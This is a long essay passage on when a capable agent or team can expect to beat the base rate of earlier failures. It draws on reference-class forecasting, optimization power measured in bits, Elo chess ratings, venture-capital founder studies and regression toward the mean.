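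Hanson's standard is useful for claims about strong agents. Optimization power is an abstraction about inner workings, and nobody has ranked companies by it. The number of comparable projects a company has finished is a surface feature that anyone can check against later results. Someone who wants an exemption from the base rate therefore has a stronger case citing finished projects than optimization power, although Yudkowsky could fairly answer that surface features don't help with an agent unlike any before it.

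### What counts as an outside view?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, once urged people to use the outside view far more than comes naturally. By 2021 he thought the term was doing more harm than good and that everyone should stop using it. He had heard people apply it to extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting an idea because it sounded weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. His lists of things people called outside views and inside views both included the same model of when advanced AI would arrive.

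Kokotajlo likes reference classes and most of the other methods people call the "outside view", but he objects to people treating the good reputation of one method as support for all the others. Experiments on homework and shopping show that it helps to ask how long something took last time. They don't support dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He wanted people to name the method they were using, because anyone who says "reference class" can expect to be asked which class and why, while saying "outside view" makes those questions easier to avoid. Yudkowsky gloomily predicted that people would keep doing the same things and call them all "reference class forecasting".

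One respondent defended the term with evidence from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, in which people estimate the chances of political and economic events. A forecaster estimating the chance of a coup in Venezuela in the next five years could look at Latin American countries, oil exporters, governments in economic crisis, or Venezuela's own past. There is no rule for choosing the right class, so forecasters have to use their judgement. The best of them still do well, which is evidence that reference class tennis is not always fatal to a forecast. Tetlock advises starting from outside views and then adjusting cautiously.

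This is decent evidence that people can choose sensible reference classes for questions of that kind. Coups and elections have happened many times, and forecasters who answer many questions can find out whether their choices work. Yudkowsky observed that some of their successes come from extending a 20-year trend for another five years. The respondent agreed that the freedom to choose a class might do far more damage elsewhere. But another participant pointed out that even Christmas shopping requires a choice, since one could count the last ten years or every year since becoming an adult. It seems better to say that some questions leave much more room for choice than others than to say that some have a proper reference class and others don't.

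The same respondent thought people had wrongly ignored the class of earlier comparisons between AI and insects. Some forecasters argued that AI had recently reached the intelligence of an insect, at about the time computers reached the power of an insect's brain, and that human-level AI should therefore arrive once computers matched the human brain. But Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and Nick Bostrom had all compared AI to insects before the end of the 1990s, so the impression was evidently easy to get. Someone else in the discussion thought Bostrom's remark might have been a quip, and the respondent accepted that the old comparisons would count for less against a claim based on careful study of real insects.

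That is a good reason for leaving a reference class. The earlier comparisons were unreliable because they rested on loose impressions, and a careful study would not share that fault. A team that wants to set aside the record of failed curriculum projects could argue the same way by finding out what stopped the others and showing that the same thing won't stop its own project. If the others stopped because a minister lost interest, being better than the earlier teams is a much weaker argument.

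### Is this project different?

Managers who think their project is unlike any other are often wrong. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues looked at 219 IT projects whose leaders had rated how unique they were, and 59 scored seven or more out of ten. When they compared those 59 with 6,219 other projects, they found that the same organisation or industry had already done something similar in every case. Five of the 59 were bank projects to comply with new regulations, but each bank had completed similar work before, and every other bank under the same regulator faced the same rules. Of the 23 projects that scored nine or ten, 18 replaced old computer systems.

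The link between these scores and cost overruns was strongest for the worst overruns. In the curve that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to the 167 projects with cost data, the risk of going at least 76 percent over budget rose from 1 percent at the bottom of the scale to 37 percent at the top. They explain that managers who believe nobody has done the same thing don't try to learn from earlier projects.

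The explanation is plausible, but the managers gave their scores after the projects had ended, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues admit that they cannot statistically rule out that the overruns influenced the scores. They doubt that this explains the whole relationship, because the scores were also associated with complex systems, unknowns in the design and shifting requirements. *The Uniqueness Trap* is less cautious and calls the bias the cause of the overruns "from a statistical perspective", which is more than one interview after the event can establish. The lack of a link between the scores and delay also counts against the explanation, since managers who refuse to learn from others should finish late as well as over budget, and the researchers' own example of the bias, Kahneman's textbook, was a project that ran late.

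Finding a precedent also doesn't settle which base rate to use. One manager gave a top score to the installation of a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic. This surprised his chief information officer, because the company already ran the package at nearly 1,000 other sites. But nobody had used it in the country before, and the manager couldn't find local developers who knew it. His project was both a routine installation and a project whose staff were new to the technology, and the second class may well have a worse record. The chief information officer told him to fly to headquarters and promised to send experienced developers. This made the project more like a routine installation, which was more useful than arguing about its class.

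Flyvbjerg and colleagues have asked hundreds of managers for an example of a truly unique project and say that discussion has ruled out every suggestion. When someone at a conference proposed mobile texting, others replied that the telegraph, the radio and the fax machine had come first. The inventors might have learned from these loose precedents to expect slow growth followed by rapid growth, but the precedents would have helped little in estimating how many messages people would send. Hardly anything could count as unique by a standard this generous, so the managers' failure to find an example isn't very informative.

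A class of past projects can still provide a minimum estimate of risk when it clearly doesn't match the new project. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to know how much the nuclear industry should pay towards closing its reactors and storing the waste. No country had carried out such a programme, and Flyvbjerg at first said that he couldn't help. The official had noticed that consultants put the risk of extra cost below the usual risk for roads and railways, which made no sense to him because people have been building those for generations. He proposed treating the transport figures as a minimum and raising the payments as Sweden learned more, and the government adopted the approach.

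The official could use dissimilar projects because he knew in which direction they differed from his own. *The Uniqueness Trap* instead recommends dividing an unfamiliar project into familiar parts. At one large bank, teams that thought their programmes were unique could still ask colleagues how long it took to set up a test environment. NASA's leaders similarly objected to people who thought Apollo was exceptional, and said that the knowledge and technology for reaching the Moon already existed. But the parts also have to work together, and we may learn little from their separate records about how often that goes wrong.

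The Swedish argument could also work in favour of a strong agent. If a team is at least as good as its predecessors in every way that affects the result, and its task is no harder than theirs, its chance of success is at least as high as their success rate. Fox's team failed the first condition, since he rated it slightly below average. Many strong teams would fail the second, because they use their strength to attempt something harder. A team that meets both conditions still can't tell from the old rate how much higher its own chances are.

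## How can anyone expect an optimizer to succeed without knowing its plan?

A weak chess player watching Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, cannot reliably predict his moves, because anyone who could would play as well as he does. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it then means for the spectator to believe that Kasparov is better than an ordinary grandmaster. The spectator would guess the same next move for either man, whichever looks best to a weak player, but can still forecast different results. Believing that Kasparov is stronger means putting more probability on final positions in which he has won, without knowing how he will reach any of them.

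In another example, Yudkowsky is in an unfamiliar city, and a friend drives him to the airport. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident they will get there, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in a different part of town. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city, and plans well enough to get him there.

This reasoning doesn't use the details of a plan, so it avoids the mistake Kahneman's team made when it forecast from its chapter outline. If the reasoning works for projects, a strong enough team can expect to succeed before anyone knows how it will deal with each obstacle.

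One commenter on the essay objected that everyone knows a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though nobody can calculate its path off the bumpers, and that this doesn't make gravity intelligent. Others replied that a barrier would stop the ball, and that someone who knew how it tends to bounce could predict where it will end up without mentioning goals. Another commenter compared Kasparov and the driver to a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20°C although nobody can say in advance when it will turn the heating on. On this account, a system that steers can be recognized because it produces a steady result through varying actions.

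This suggests looking at how a team has handled setbacks. A builder who finished on time despite a strike, and again after a supplier went bankrupt, has shown more ability to recover from them than one who finished twice without any trouble. But even a thermostat fails when the night is too cold for its heater, and its past steadiness doesn't show how cold that is.

Yudkowsky's examples also have good base rates. Nearly everyone who sets out for an airport by car gets there, so the outside view and the friend's abilities both lead us to expect the friend to arrive. Kasparov's wins would surprise someone who knew only how average players do against grandmasters. As the commenter with the thermostat pointed out, we can predict those wins because Kasparov's record shows he can beat ordinary masters. So the forecast rests on a reference class made up of his own games. If the same friend offered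 to build an airport, knowing that they planned well and wanted to finish would be much less reassuring.

### How far can a rating outweigh the average?

Chess players can put numbers on this argument. The Elo system gives each player a rating and adjusts it after every game. A player whose rating is *d* points above the opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half, so a player's expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. Every 400 points of rating advantage multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. A 400-point advantage therefore gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and an 800-point advantage gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

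Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, studied 3.9 million tournament chess games and found a median player rating of 1951 before the Covid pandemic. Against a grandmaster rated 2400, a player at that median has an expected score of about 0.07, while a player rated 2800 has an expected score of 0.91. Anyone who forecast the 2800-rated player's result from the typical player's record would be badly wrong, even with data from a million more games by typical players.

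The chess program Stockfish is a more extreme case. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts its rating at 3700, compared with Magnus Carlsen's human record of 2882. The gap implies odds of about 100 to one in Stockfish's favour, though this figure is rough because chess programs earn their ratings mostly by playing each other.

Much weaker players do sometimes win. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) lists a win by a player rated 1551 over one rated 2573. The formula gives the weaker player an expected score of about one in 360, so a large collection of games should contain a few such results. But big favourites also score less than the formula predicts. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, reports that the chess statistician Jeff Sonas looked at 199 games from 2022 and 2023 between players rated 2600 to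 2799 and opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 96.5 percent. The formula predicts 97 percent even for the smallest possible gap, just over 600 points, and most of the gaps must have been larger.

An error this small can make the forecast risk several times too low, as when a forecaster expects favourites to drop one point in a hundred and they drop three or four. People who infer near-certain success from a huge advantage in ability should expect similar errors, even in a game with as much data as chess.

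### Optimization power in bits

Outside chess, there is usually no opponent with a rating. *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes counting outcomes instead. One lists everything that could have happened, ranks it by the agent's preferences, and finds the share of outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The optimization power in bits is then

−log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

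Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the agent brings about the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the share is a quarter and the power is 2 bits. Each extra bit halves the share, so the best outcome would have given 3 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others without the agent, we add up the probabilities of the outcomes that are at least as good instead of counting them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that reviews several such measures, defines optimization power this way. Two bits then means that a result at least this good had a one-in-four chance of happening without the agent.

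Yudkowsky suggests inferring what an agent wants from some of its past behaviour, then inferring its power from how well it gets what it wants, and using both to predict new outcomes. He accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems and treats the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

The default probabilities are hard to choose, and a commenter on the 2023 post calls finding the default distribution "the entire problem". The commenter points out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the number of bits depends on the surroundings as well as on the person. To give the taco a lower default probability in the desert, one must already know how much harder the task is there, which is close to what one hoped to measure.

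The measure also depends on knowing what the agent wanted. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a billion, so a mind that wanted exactly the sequence that came up would get credit for 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that we should suppose such a mind exists only if knowing its goal and power lets us describe later events more briefly than we could without that knowledge. For a project, this means we have to specify the goal before we know the result, so that a founder whose company goes bankrupt can't say afterward that the aim was to learn about business.

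Measuring optimization in bits can give odd results even when the goal is known. One commenter imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first earns vastly more bits. Someone who wants nothing more than to watch television all day would also score very well.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a different measure, of how goal-directed a system is, that can work with a range of possible goals instead of one known goal. It applies to formal models of decisions, so to use it on a planned railway, someone would first have to model what could affect the railway, which is much of what a forecaster doesn't know.

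Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noticed that a fairly improbable success can count against a claim of great power. If an optimizer would certainly achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that the optimizer wasn't at work, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The same reasoning applies to a team that supposedly could transform an industry but has had only a modest success in ten years of trying.

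### Random outcomes and earlier teams

A pack of 52 cards has about 2^226 possible orders, so a child who sorts a shuffled pack into one particular order has achieved about 226 bits of optimization. Opening a safe with a six-digit code takes only about 20 bits, because there are a million possible codes, but few people could do it without being told the code. Sorting a second pack doubles the child's total to about 451 bits but takes no more skill.

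Optimization power in bits measures how much better an agent does than chance, whereas a failure rate shows how often earlier people failed when they were trying to succeed. About 60 percent of Fox's curriculum teams finished, so relative to those teams, finishing is worth −log₂ 0.6, or about 0.7 bits. By the same calculation, the 6.7 percent approval rate for new drugs makes an approval worth about 3.9 bits. An effective drug would be worth far more bits relative to a random mixture of chemicals, though nobody can say how many.

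The companies whose drugs failed also had hundreds of bits, so subtracting those 3.9 bits from a company's hundreds doesn't show that it has far more power than it needs.

Measuring both sides against chance doesn't solve this. Suppose earlier teams typically achieved 90 bits on some task and a new team achieves 100. Its result is 1,024 times rarer than theirs among random outcomes, but we can't tell how rare it is among the results of able teams. Perhaps a third of them reached 100 bits, or none did.

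Kasparov's spectator avoids the difficulty by comparing him with another player, and Elo ratings are likewise based entirely on comparisons between players. Free chess programs improved greatly in late 2020, and Ben-Moshe and Genesove found that the share of draws then rose from about 24 to 28 percent. Draws are more common between strong players, and judging by them, a rating of 2000 after the pandemic corresponded to one of 2144 before it. Yet the spread of ratings barely changed, which fits with players at all levels having improved. Ratings are good for predicting games between players but can't show whether everyone has got better. Bits measure distance from chance regardless of how well others do, so they can show general improvement but are not good for predicting games.

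A base rate and a measure of power can be combined if both use the same starting distribution. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), an optimizer takes a starting distribution and a level of power, and shifts probability towards the states it values most. At zero power, the distribution stays the same. In an example with four states, a power of 1 makes the best two states more likely than they were at the start, while a power of 10 makes only the best one more likely.

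If there are only two states, success and failure, an optimizer of this type multiplies the starting odds of success. Multiplying the odds by ten raises a 1 percent chance to 9 percent and a 60 percent chance to 94 percent. A 400-point Elo advantage also multiplies even odds by ten. A forecaster could therefore start with the odds from earlier teams' record and multiply them, but only after someone had measured the new team's power relative to those teams.

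### What chess has that a new project lacks

In chess, that measurement is possible because the task stays the same, the players have long records, and they are all rated on one scale. Forecasts get much worse when any of these conditions is missing.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, whose rating is about 1100, describes playing against Stockfish. The ratings imply that titotal has at best a one-in-a-million chance of winning an ordinary game. But titotal won about 2 percent of games when Stockfish started without a rook, about half when it started without two bishops, and about 90 percent when it started without its queen. The ratings didn't predict these results because they came from games with a full set of pieces. Programmers have since built a chess program specially for starting without a queen, so Stockfish's results don't show the limit of what a program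 can do in that position. Similarly, a company's excellent record may not predict how its next project will go if it starts with half the usual budget.

Ratings are also less reliable when they are based on few games. *Interview with Ken Regan* (Krunic, 2024) gives the example of players rated 1398 who were expected to score under 20 percent against opponents rated 1658 but scored over 30. Sonas partly blamed this on loosely awarded first ratings and on amateurs who played too few rated games.

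The international chess federation, FIDE, corrected this error in March 2024 by moving every rating between 1000 and 2000 two-fifths of the way towards 2000. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) gives the formula for the correction. The 260-point gap in Krunic's example shrank to 156 points, for which the Elo formula predicts a score of 29 percent for the weaker player, close to the actual results. FIDE could find and repair the error because it had millions of results to check the ratings against, whereas a company planning a new kind of reactor may have none.

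Projects also lack a common rating scale. Nobody knows whether an organisation that ran a good Olympic Games should be rated higher than one that developed a successful drug, or how many points either success should add to the rating of a team that wants to build a reactor.

Chess players can also see the whole board. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* points out that this lets them look many moves ahead, whereas people often have to make real decisions with limited information. Yudkowsky's trust in his driver similarly depended on the friend knowing the city. The team on a first-of-its-kind project may want to succeed and plan superbly, but it can't learn from anyone who has done the same thing before.

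More ordinary projects can come closer to chess. A team with the usual 60 percent chance of finishing a school curriculum would finish nine in a row only about 1 percent of the time. A team that did so would score about 6.6 bits against other curriculum teams, and that baseline is relevant to its tenth attempt. Few teams have a record that long, and luck is much harder to rule out with only two or three successes.

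## How far should evidence of ability move an estimate away from the base rate?

Even one or two successes are some evidence of ability, and there is a standard way to combine such evidence with a base rate. One turns the base rate into odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among teams that succeed than among teams that fail:

new odds of success = prior odds × likelihood ratio

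Fox's 60 percent finishing rate means odds of 3 to 2. Suppose half of the curriculum teams that finished had signed with a publisher at the start, but only a tenth of those that gave up had. The likelihood ratio is then 5, which raises the odds for a team with a publisher to 15 to 2, or an 88 percent chance of finishing. For a project with a base rate of 1 percent, the same likelihood ratio raises the chance to only about 5 percent.

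How much a trait should raise an estimate of success depends on how much more common it is among people who succeeded than among people who failed, so it has to be recorded for both groups. If 95 percent of successful founders worked very hard, and 90 percent of failed founders worked just as hard, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. Learning that a founder works that hard would then raise a 10 percent chance of success to only 10.5 percent.

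### What is one success worth?

*Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) covers 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that had raised venture capital by 2000. It counts a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to, by the end of 2007. Josh Lerner, one of the economists, summarized the results before publication in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*. Founders who had already taken a company public succeeded 30 percent of the time in their next venture, compared with 18 percent for first-time founders and 20 percent for founders who had failed before.

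A 30 percent chance is odds of about 0.43 to 1, and an 18 percent chance is about 0.22 to 1, so one earlier success multiplied the odds by 1.95. Raising a 1 percent chance to 50 percent means multiplying the odds by 99, which would take about seven such successes if they were independent and equally informative. The estimates of the fictional Yudkowsky and his sceptic, 10 percent and 0.1 percent, also differ by about seven such successes.

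The rates changed a little in the published paper. It also gives rates per company, counting a company as experienced if any of its founders was experienced.

| Figures | Succeeded before | First-time | Failed before | Odds multiplied by | Successes needed to go from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerner's summary | 30% | 18% | 20% | 1.95 | 7 |
| Published, per founder | 30% | 21% | 22% | 1.6 | 9 or 10 |
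| Published, per company | 31% | 17% | 21% | 2.1 | 6 |

Whichever row one uses, a single success is decent evidence but does not come close to offsetting a very low base rate. The rates cover only founders who attracted investors a second time, and investors presumably turned down some of the weaker ones. That may be why founders who had failed did no worse than newcomers, even though a failure should lower an estimate of ability if a success raises it. Failed founders may also have learned from the experience, but Gompers and colleagues found no clear benefit from experience once they had accounted for earlier success.

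Assuming that all successes are equally informative can make an estimate much too low or much too high. In the invented field from earlier, a tenth of the teams succeed 60 percent of the time and the rest succeed 1 percent of the time. A team we know nothing about has a 7 percent chance of success. After one success, it's 87 percent likely to belong to the better group, and its chance of succeeding again is 52 percent. A second success raises that chance only to 60 percent, and further successes can't raise it higher, because even the best teams in this field fail 40 percent of the time. How much a success is worth depends on how much the agents differ, and among venture-backed founders one success was worth a factor of about two.

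Signs of ability also aren't always independent, so multiplying their factors can overstate the chance of success. First-time founders succeeded 21 percent of the time with an experienced venture capital firm behind them and 14 percent with an inexperienced one, a factor of about 1.6 in the odds. That factor doesn't carry over to founders who had already succeeded, who did so again about 32 percent of the time with either kind of investor. Experienced investors may be better at spotting talent, but any investor can recognize it in a founder who has taken a company public.

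### Skill or reputation?

Earlier success might predict later success because it reveals skill or, as Gompers and colleagues suggest, because a reputation for skill attracts resources. Engineers would rather join a founder who has succeeded before, and customers are more willing to buy from a company they expect to survive. Even a founder whose first success was luck would then have an advantage in the next venture.

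To separate the two, the economists divided success into timing and management. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52 percent eventually went public, compared with only 18 percent of those founded in 1985. They therefore attributed a successful 1983 founder's result mostly to timing and a successful 1985 founder's mostly to management. Good timing and good management predicted success in the next venture by similar amounts. Founders with good timing also later outperformed others in their new industry, but good managers did not later choose better times and places. If the two skills simply went together, good managers should have shown better timing too, so the economists think a reputation for good timing had brought founders better staff and customers.

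They also conclude that timing is a skill, because founders who timed their first company well tended to time the next one well. That evidence is weaker, because the pattern was no longer statistically detectable after they controlled for both the industry and the year of the second company. The pattern also came mainly from the internet and biotechnology industries, so some of these founders may just have stayed in an industry that kept booming.

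*The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2017) found no such skill among investors. It examined American venture capital firms' investments between 1961 and 2006, about 15 percent of which ended with the company going public. For each extra company that went public among a firm's first five investments, the share of its later investments that went public was about two percentage points higher. This multiplies the odds by only about 1.15, much less than a founder's earlier success does, though an investor has less control over a company than its founder does.

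About half of this advantage came from continuing to invest in the same regions and industries. The early winners had mostly succeeded because of where and when they invested, since other firms that invested there also did well. They were no better than other firms at finding the next such place. But their early success seems to have brought them better deals. They moved towards later funding rounds, where it's easier to tell whether a company is good, and joined larger groups of investors. Nanda and colleagues found that differences in these habits accounted for half to three quarters of the remaining advantage.

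For someone forecasting a founder's next company, it may not matter whether skill or reputation explains the founder's past success, because both raise the new company's chances. The distinction matters when the project needs something reputation can't supply. A famous founder can hire better chemists, for example, but the project will still fail if the drug doesn't work.

A second success is weaker evidence of ability if the first made it easier to get. *Underdogs and one-hit wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2023) shows that someone who fails and then succeeds can have higher expected ability than someone who succeeds twice, because the person who failed had to overcome the effects of that failure. So the seven successes in the calculation could be much weaker evidence than seven independent ones, particularly if each paid for the next.

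### Moving back towards the average

The venture capital firms that started well drifted back towards the industry average as they made more investments, and those that started badly improved. One would expect this from regression toward the mean, since extreme results tend to be followed by less extreme ones when luck contributed to them. The firms with the best early results were on average luckier than the rest, and there was no reason for their luck to continue.

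People tend to make forecasts as extreme as their impressions, even when the outcome is hard to predict. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, describe an editor who reads a novel and thinks that only one in twenty recent books of its type impressed him more. Asked to predict its sales, he would probably put it in the top 5 percent, although he knows that book sales are very hard to predict.

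Their correction has five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds the average result in that class, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how well such estimates have predicted results in the past, and then moves the estimate back towards the average:

estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between earlier judgements and what happened. If the judgements were useless, *r* is 0 and the estimate is the average, while if they were perfect, *r* is 1 and the intuitive estimate needs no adjustment.

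Suppose books of this type sell 4,000 copies on average and the editor expects this one to sell 12,000. He has no record of his past forecasts, but he thinks he could pick the better seller from two manuscripts 80 percent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky double that proportion and subtract one, which gives 0.6 as a rough value for *r*, the correlation between his forecasts and sales. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. The shortcut is crude. If forecasts and sales both followed bell curves, 80 percent accuracy on pairs would mean a correlation of about 0.8 and a forecast of nearly 10,500. The editor may also be overestimating his accuracy, since people remember the times when a strong first impression was right.

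Suppose the team had been the best Fox had ever seen. The teams he remembered finishing took seven to ten years, so we can assume an average of 8.5. Intuition would match the best team with the best result and predict seven years. If ratings like Fox's had a correlation of 0.5 with completion times, the corrected estimate would move only halfway from the average to seven, giving 7.75 years. To justify an estimate near two years, he would have needed a reason to think the team was outside the range of everything he had seen.

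Measured values of *r* vary widely. Nanda and colleagues cite a study that found a correlation of almost 0.5 between the returns of one private equity fund and the same firm's next fund, and of nearly 0.7 for venture capital. For mutual funds, which buy publicly traded shares, the correlation is close to zero. An investor should expect a venture capital firm to keep well over half of its lead over the average in its next fund, and a mutual fund to keep almost none. A correlation of 0.7 doesn't prove that the managers are skilled, since access to good deals would also produce it.

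A moderate correlation also leaves a forecast almost as uncertain as before. Kahneman and Tversky calculate that with an *r* of 0.4, the range of likely results for one book is only 8 percent narrower than the range for its whole class. A team whose ability puts it somewhat above average still faces nearly the full range of outcomes, including the bad ones.

They concede that the corrected forecasts stay so close to the average that they will hardly ever predict an exceptional success, though such successes do happen. They answer that a fallible forecaster can predict a few of these successes only by wrongly predicting many others. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the errors matter. A venture capitalist who can afford to lose nine investments out of ten may be happy to back many failures to get one success, but should still not believe that each investment will probably succeed.

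### When a huge success is weaker evidence

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) found that correctly predicting a big hit can be a sign of poor judgement. One reason is that forecasters who make many extreme predictions will sometimes be right. Cautious forecasters rarely predict big hits, so the people who call them correctly include many who predict them all the time.

Similarly, the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability, as Denrell and Liu (2012) showed with simple mathematical models in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. Suppose 1,000 able teams work in ordinary markets, where 200 of them do well and one becomes enormous. Another 1,000 teams are less able but work in markets where early popularity brings more popularity, so only 50 do well but ten become enormous. Of the 250 teams that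 do well, 80 percent are able, compared with only one of the 11 that become enormous. Doing well therefore multiplies the odds that a team is able by four, while becoming enormous divides them by ten.

In pop music, a bigger hit doesn't always seem to predict a more successful next single. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) reports an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American singles chart between 1980 and 2008. For acts that reached the top 20, the next single could be expected to peak at about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single, so a record company choosing between two unknown acts might do better to sign the one with the smaller hit.

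The greatest successes can be weaker evidence of ability than lesser ones, but only when luck can produce an extreme result more easily than skill can. Nobody gets a chess rating like Stockfish's by luck, so the highest rating is still the best evidence of strength. The misleading range isn't always at the top, either. When Liu and Tsay asked academics which papers had been most influential, it was in the middle, where moderately famous papers with more citations could get fewer votes. How much to discount a great success therefore depends on how people in that field come to succeed on such a scale, and whether an ordinary team with a lucky start could have done it.

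The number of competitors also matters. The organisation theorist James March modelled firms whose results vary around different averages, some much more widely than others. As the number of firms grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be one whose results vary widely, even if its average is mediocre, so coming first among thousands may be evidence of having taken a big risk.

### Equally skilled competitors

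Luck also matters more when all the competitors are good. Suppose results are the sum of skill and luck, and both vary by the same amount among everyone who enters a field. Skill then accounts for half the variance in results, and the correlation between one result and the next is 0.5. If years of selection then remove the weaker people until skill varies only a third as widely among those who remain, the variance of skill falls to a ninth while the variance of luck stays the same, so the correlation falls to 0.1. Someone who beats the average by ten points should expect to beat it by five next time in the first group, but by only one in the second.

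According to Liu and Tsay, Wisconsin school superintendents' chances of promotion or dismissal did not vary detectably from one person to another. The reason may be, as March thought, that they had all survived several rounds of selection, which left little difference between them. Selection could also explain why the 18 large drug companies' success rates differed no more than would be expected by chance.

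Skill still matters. An amateur who took over a drug company's laboratory would presumably do far worse than any of the 18 companies. If one company were as far ahead of the others as Stockfish is ahead of human chess players, its results would be too consistent for luck to explain.

### Are founders lottery tickets?

The investor Peter Thiel thinks people attribute far too much success to luck. In a class called "You Are Not A Lottery Ticket", which Blake Masters wrote up in *Peter Thiel's CS183*, Thiel said that settling the question would require starting Facebook 1,000 times under identical conditions and counting how often it worked. Since nobody can do that, he pointed to people who had built several companies worth over a billion dollars. Steve Jobs had Apple, NeXT and Pixar, Jack Dorsey had Twitter and Square, and Elon Musk had PayPal, Tesla, SpaceX and SolarCity. Thiel called this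 the weak argument against luck and admitted that no argument on the subject is airtight.

How strongly repeated success indicates ability depends on how many people tried. If 10,000 founders each started two companies, and each company had a 1 percent chance of becoming huge by luck alone, we would expect one founder to succeed twice, so a few double successes are weak evidence of ability. Three or four in a row are much harder to explain by luck, because the chance of three is one in a million. But Thiel also mentioned the objection that such successes are one big success with the others linked to it, and Musk did put money from PayPal into Tesla and SpaceX. Musk's record is still good evidence that a few founders have a very large advantage, but it is much weaker evidence about the many founders who have succeeded once.

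Ben West, who was running a startup at the time, argued the opposite in *You are a Lottery Ticket* (2015). He described the effect in the founder study as modest, an increase in the chance of success from 20 percent to 30 percent. He also cited research in which a company's industry explained 19 percent of the variation in profits and everything else about the company explained 32 percent, with the rest unexplained. Google needed the dot-com boom and Uber needed smartphones, neither of which their founders created. West concluded that founders should spend less time on culture and fundraising and more on finding a growing market.

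Commenters objected that the profit figures came from large, established companies, not startups. West had also quoted a study in which founders' backgrounds had little effect on results, but it counted how many companies a founder had started before, not how many had succeeded. And Uber's founders chose to start when smartphones were spreading, so their timing may have been a skill. West largely agreed about the timing, since he considered choosing an industry one of a founding team's most important skills. One commenter thought that a rise from 18 to 30 percent was a pretty big effect. He added that getting a paper into a good academic conference is about as uncertain, yet nobody concludes that there are no excellent papers. West accepted that the disagreement was largely about quantities.

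The founder data give a rough idea of those quantities. Of the repeat founders, 36.7 percent had succeeded with their first company. In later ventures, the estimated success rate was 30.3 percent for founders who had succeeded the first time and 21.8 percent for those who hadn't, a difference of 8.5 points. If each founder has a fixed chance of success and one result doesn't affect the next, the variance of those chances equals the covariance between first and later results, which is 0.367 × 0.633 × 0.085, or about 0.02. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 14 percentage points, around an average chance of 25 percent.

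A yes-or-no result with a 25 percent chance has a variance of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, so differences between founders account for only about a tenth of the variation in who succeeds. West is right about that, and the true share for skill is probably smaller, because this figure also includes the effects of reputation and of staying in a good industry. Yet a founder one standard deviation above the average would succeed 39 percent of the time, and one equally far below it 11 percent. An investor would care a great deal about that difference but can't observe it directly. After seeing a founder succeed once, the investor should still put the chance of another success at only about 30 percent.

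## What limits how much ability can raise the odds?

Multiplying the odds by a large enough number takes any chance of success close to 100 percent, which can't be right if some attempts would fail whoever made them. Suppose outside causes doom 40 percent of the projects in a field, and the average team succeeds with a third of the rest. The base rate is then 20 percent. A team with ten times the average odds on the projects that aren't doomed would succeed with 83 percent of those, or 50 percent of all projects. A forecaster who multiplied the odds for the whole field by ten would expect 71 percent, although even a perfect team could reach only 60 percent.

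The height of such a ceiling is hard to determine. We can count failures from records, but we can rarely tell which projects would have failed however able the team was, and people who have failed have a motive to blame circumstances. If a team has succeeded in 60 percent of many attempts, the ceiling is at least about that high, but a better team's results might show that it is 90 percent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. Given success at the earlier stages, they put the chance of avoiding derailment by war at 70 percent, by pandemics at 90 percent and by economic depressions at 95 percent. By these estimates, the three outside causes together limit the chance of success to about 60 percent, however good the engineers are.

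The cap depends on the deadline, since a war that delays chip production by five years might ruin a plan for 2043 but not one for 2060. Working faster also helps, because the team needs outside support for less time, even if it has no more influence over whether that support lasts. If a ministry has a 5 percent chance each year of losing interest in a textbook, a team that takes eight years has a 34 percent chance of losing its support, and one that takes two years has a 10 percent chance.

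In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until a forecast is useless. If the errors double every two days, measuring the air a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. But people don't always need to predict the weather to cope with it. A rocket crew can wait for a clear day, and a festival organiser can hire a hall.

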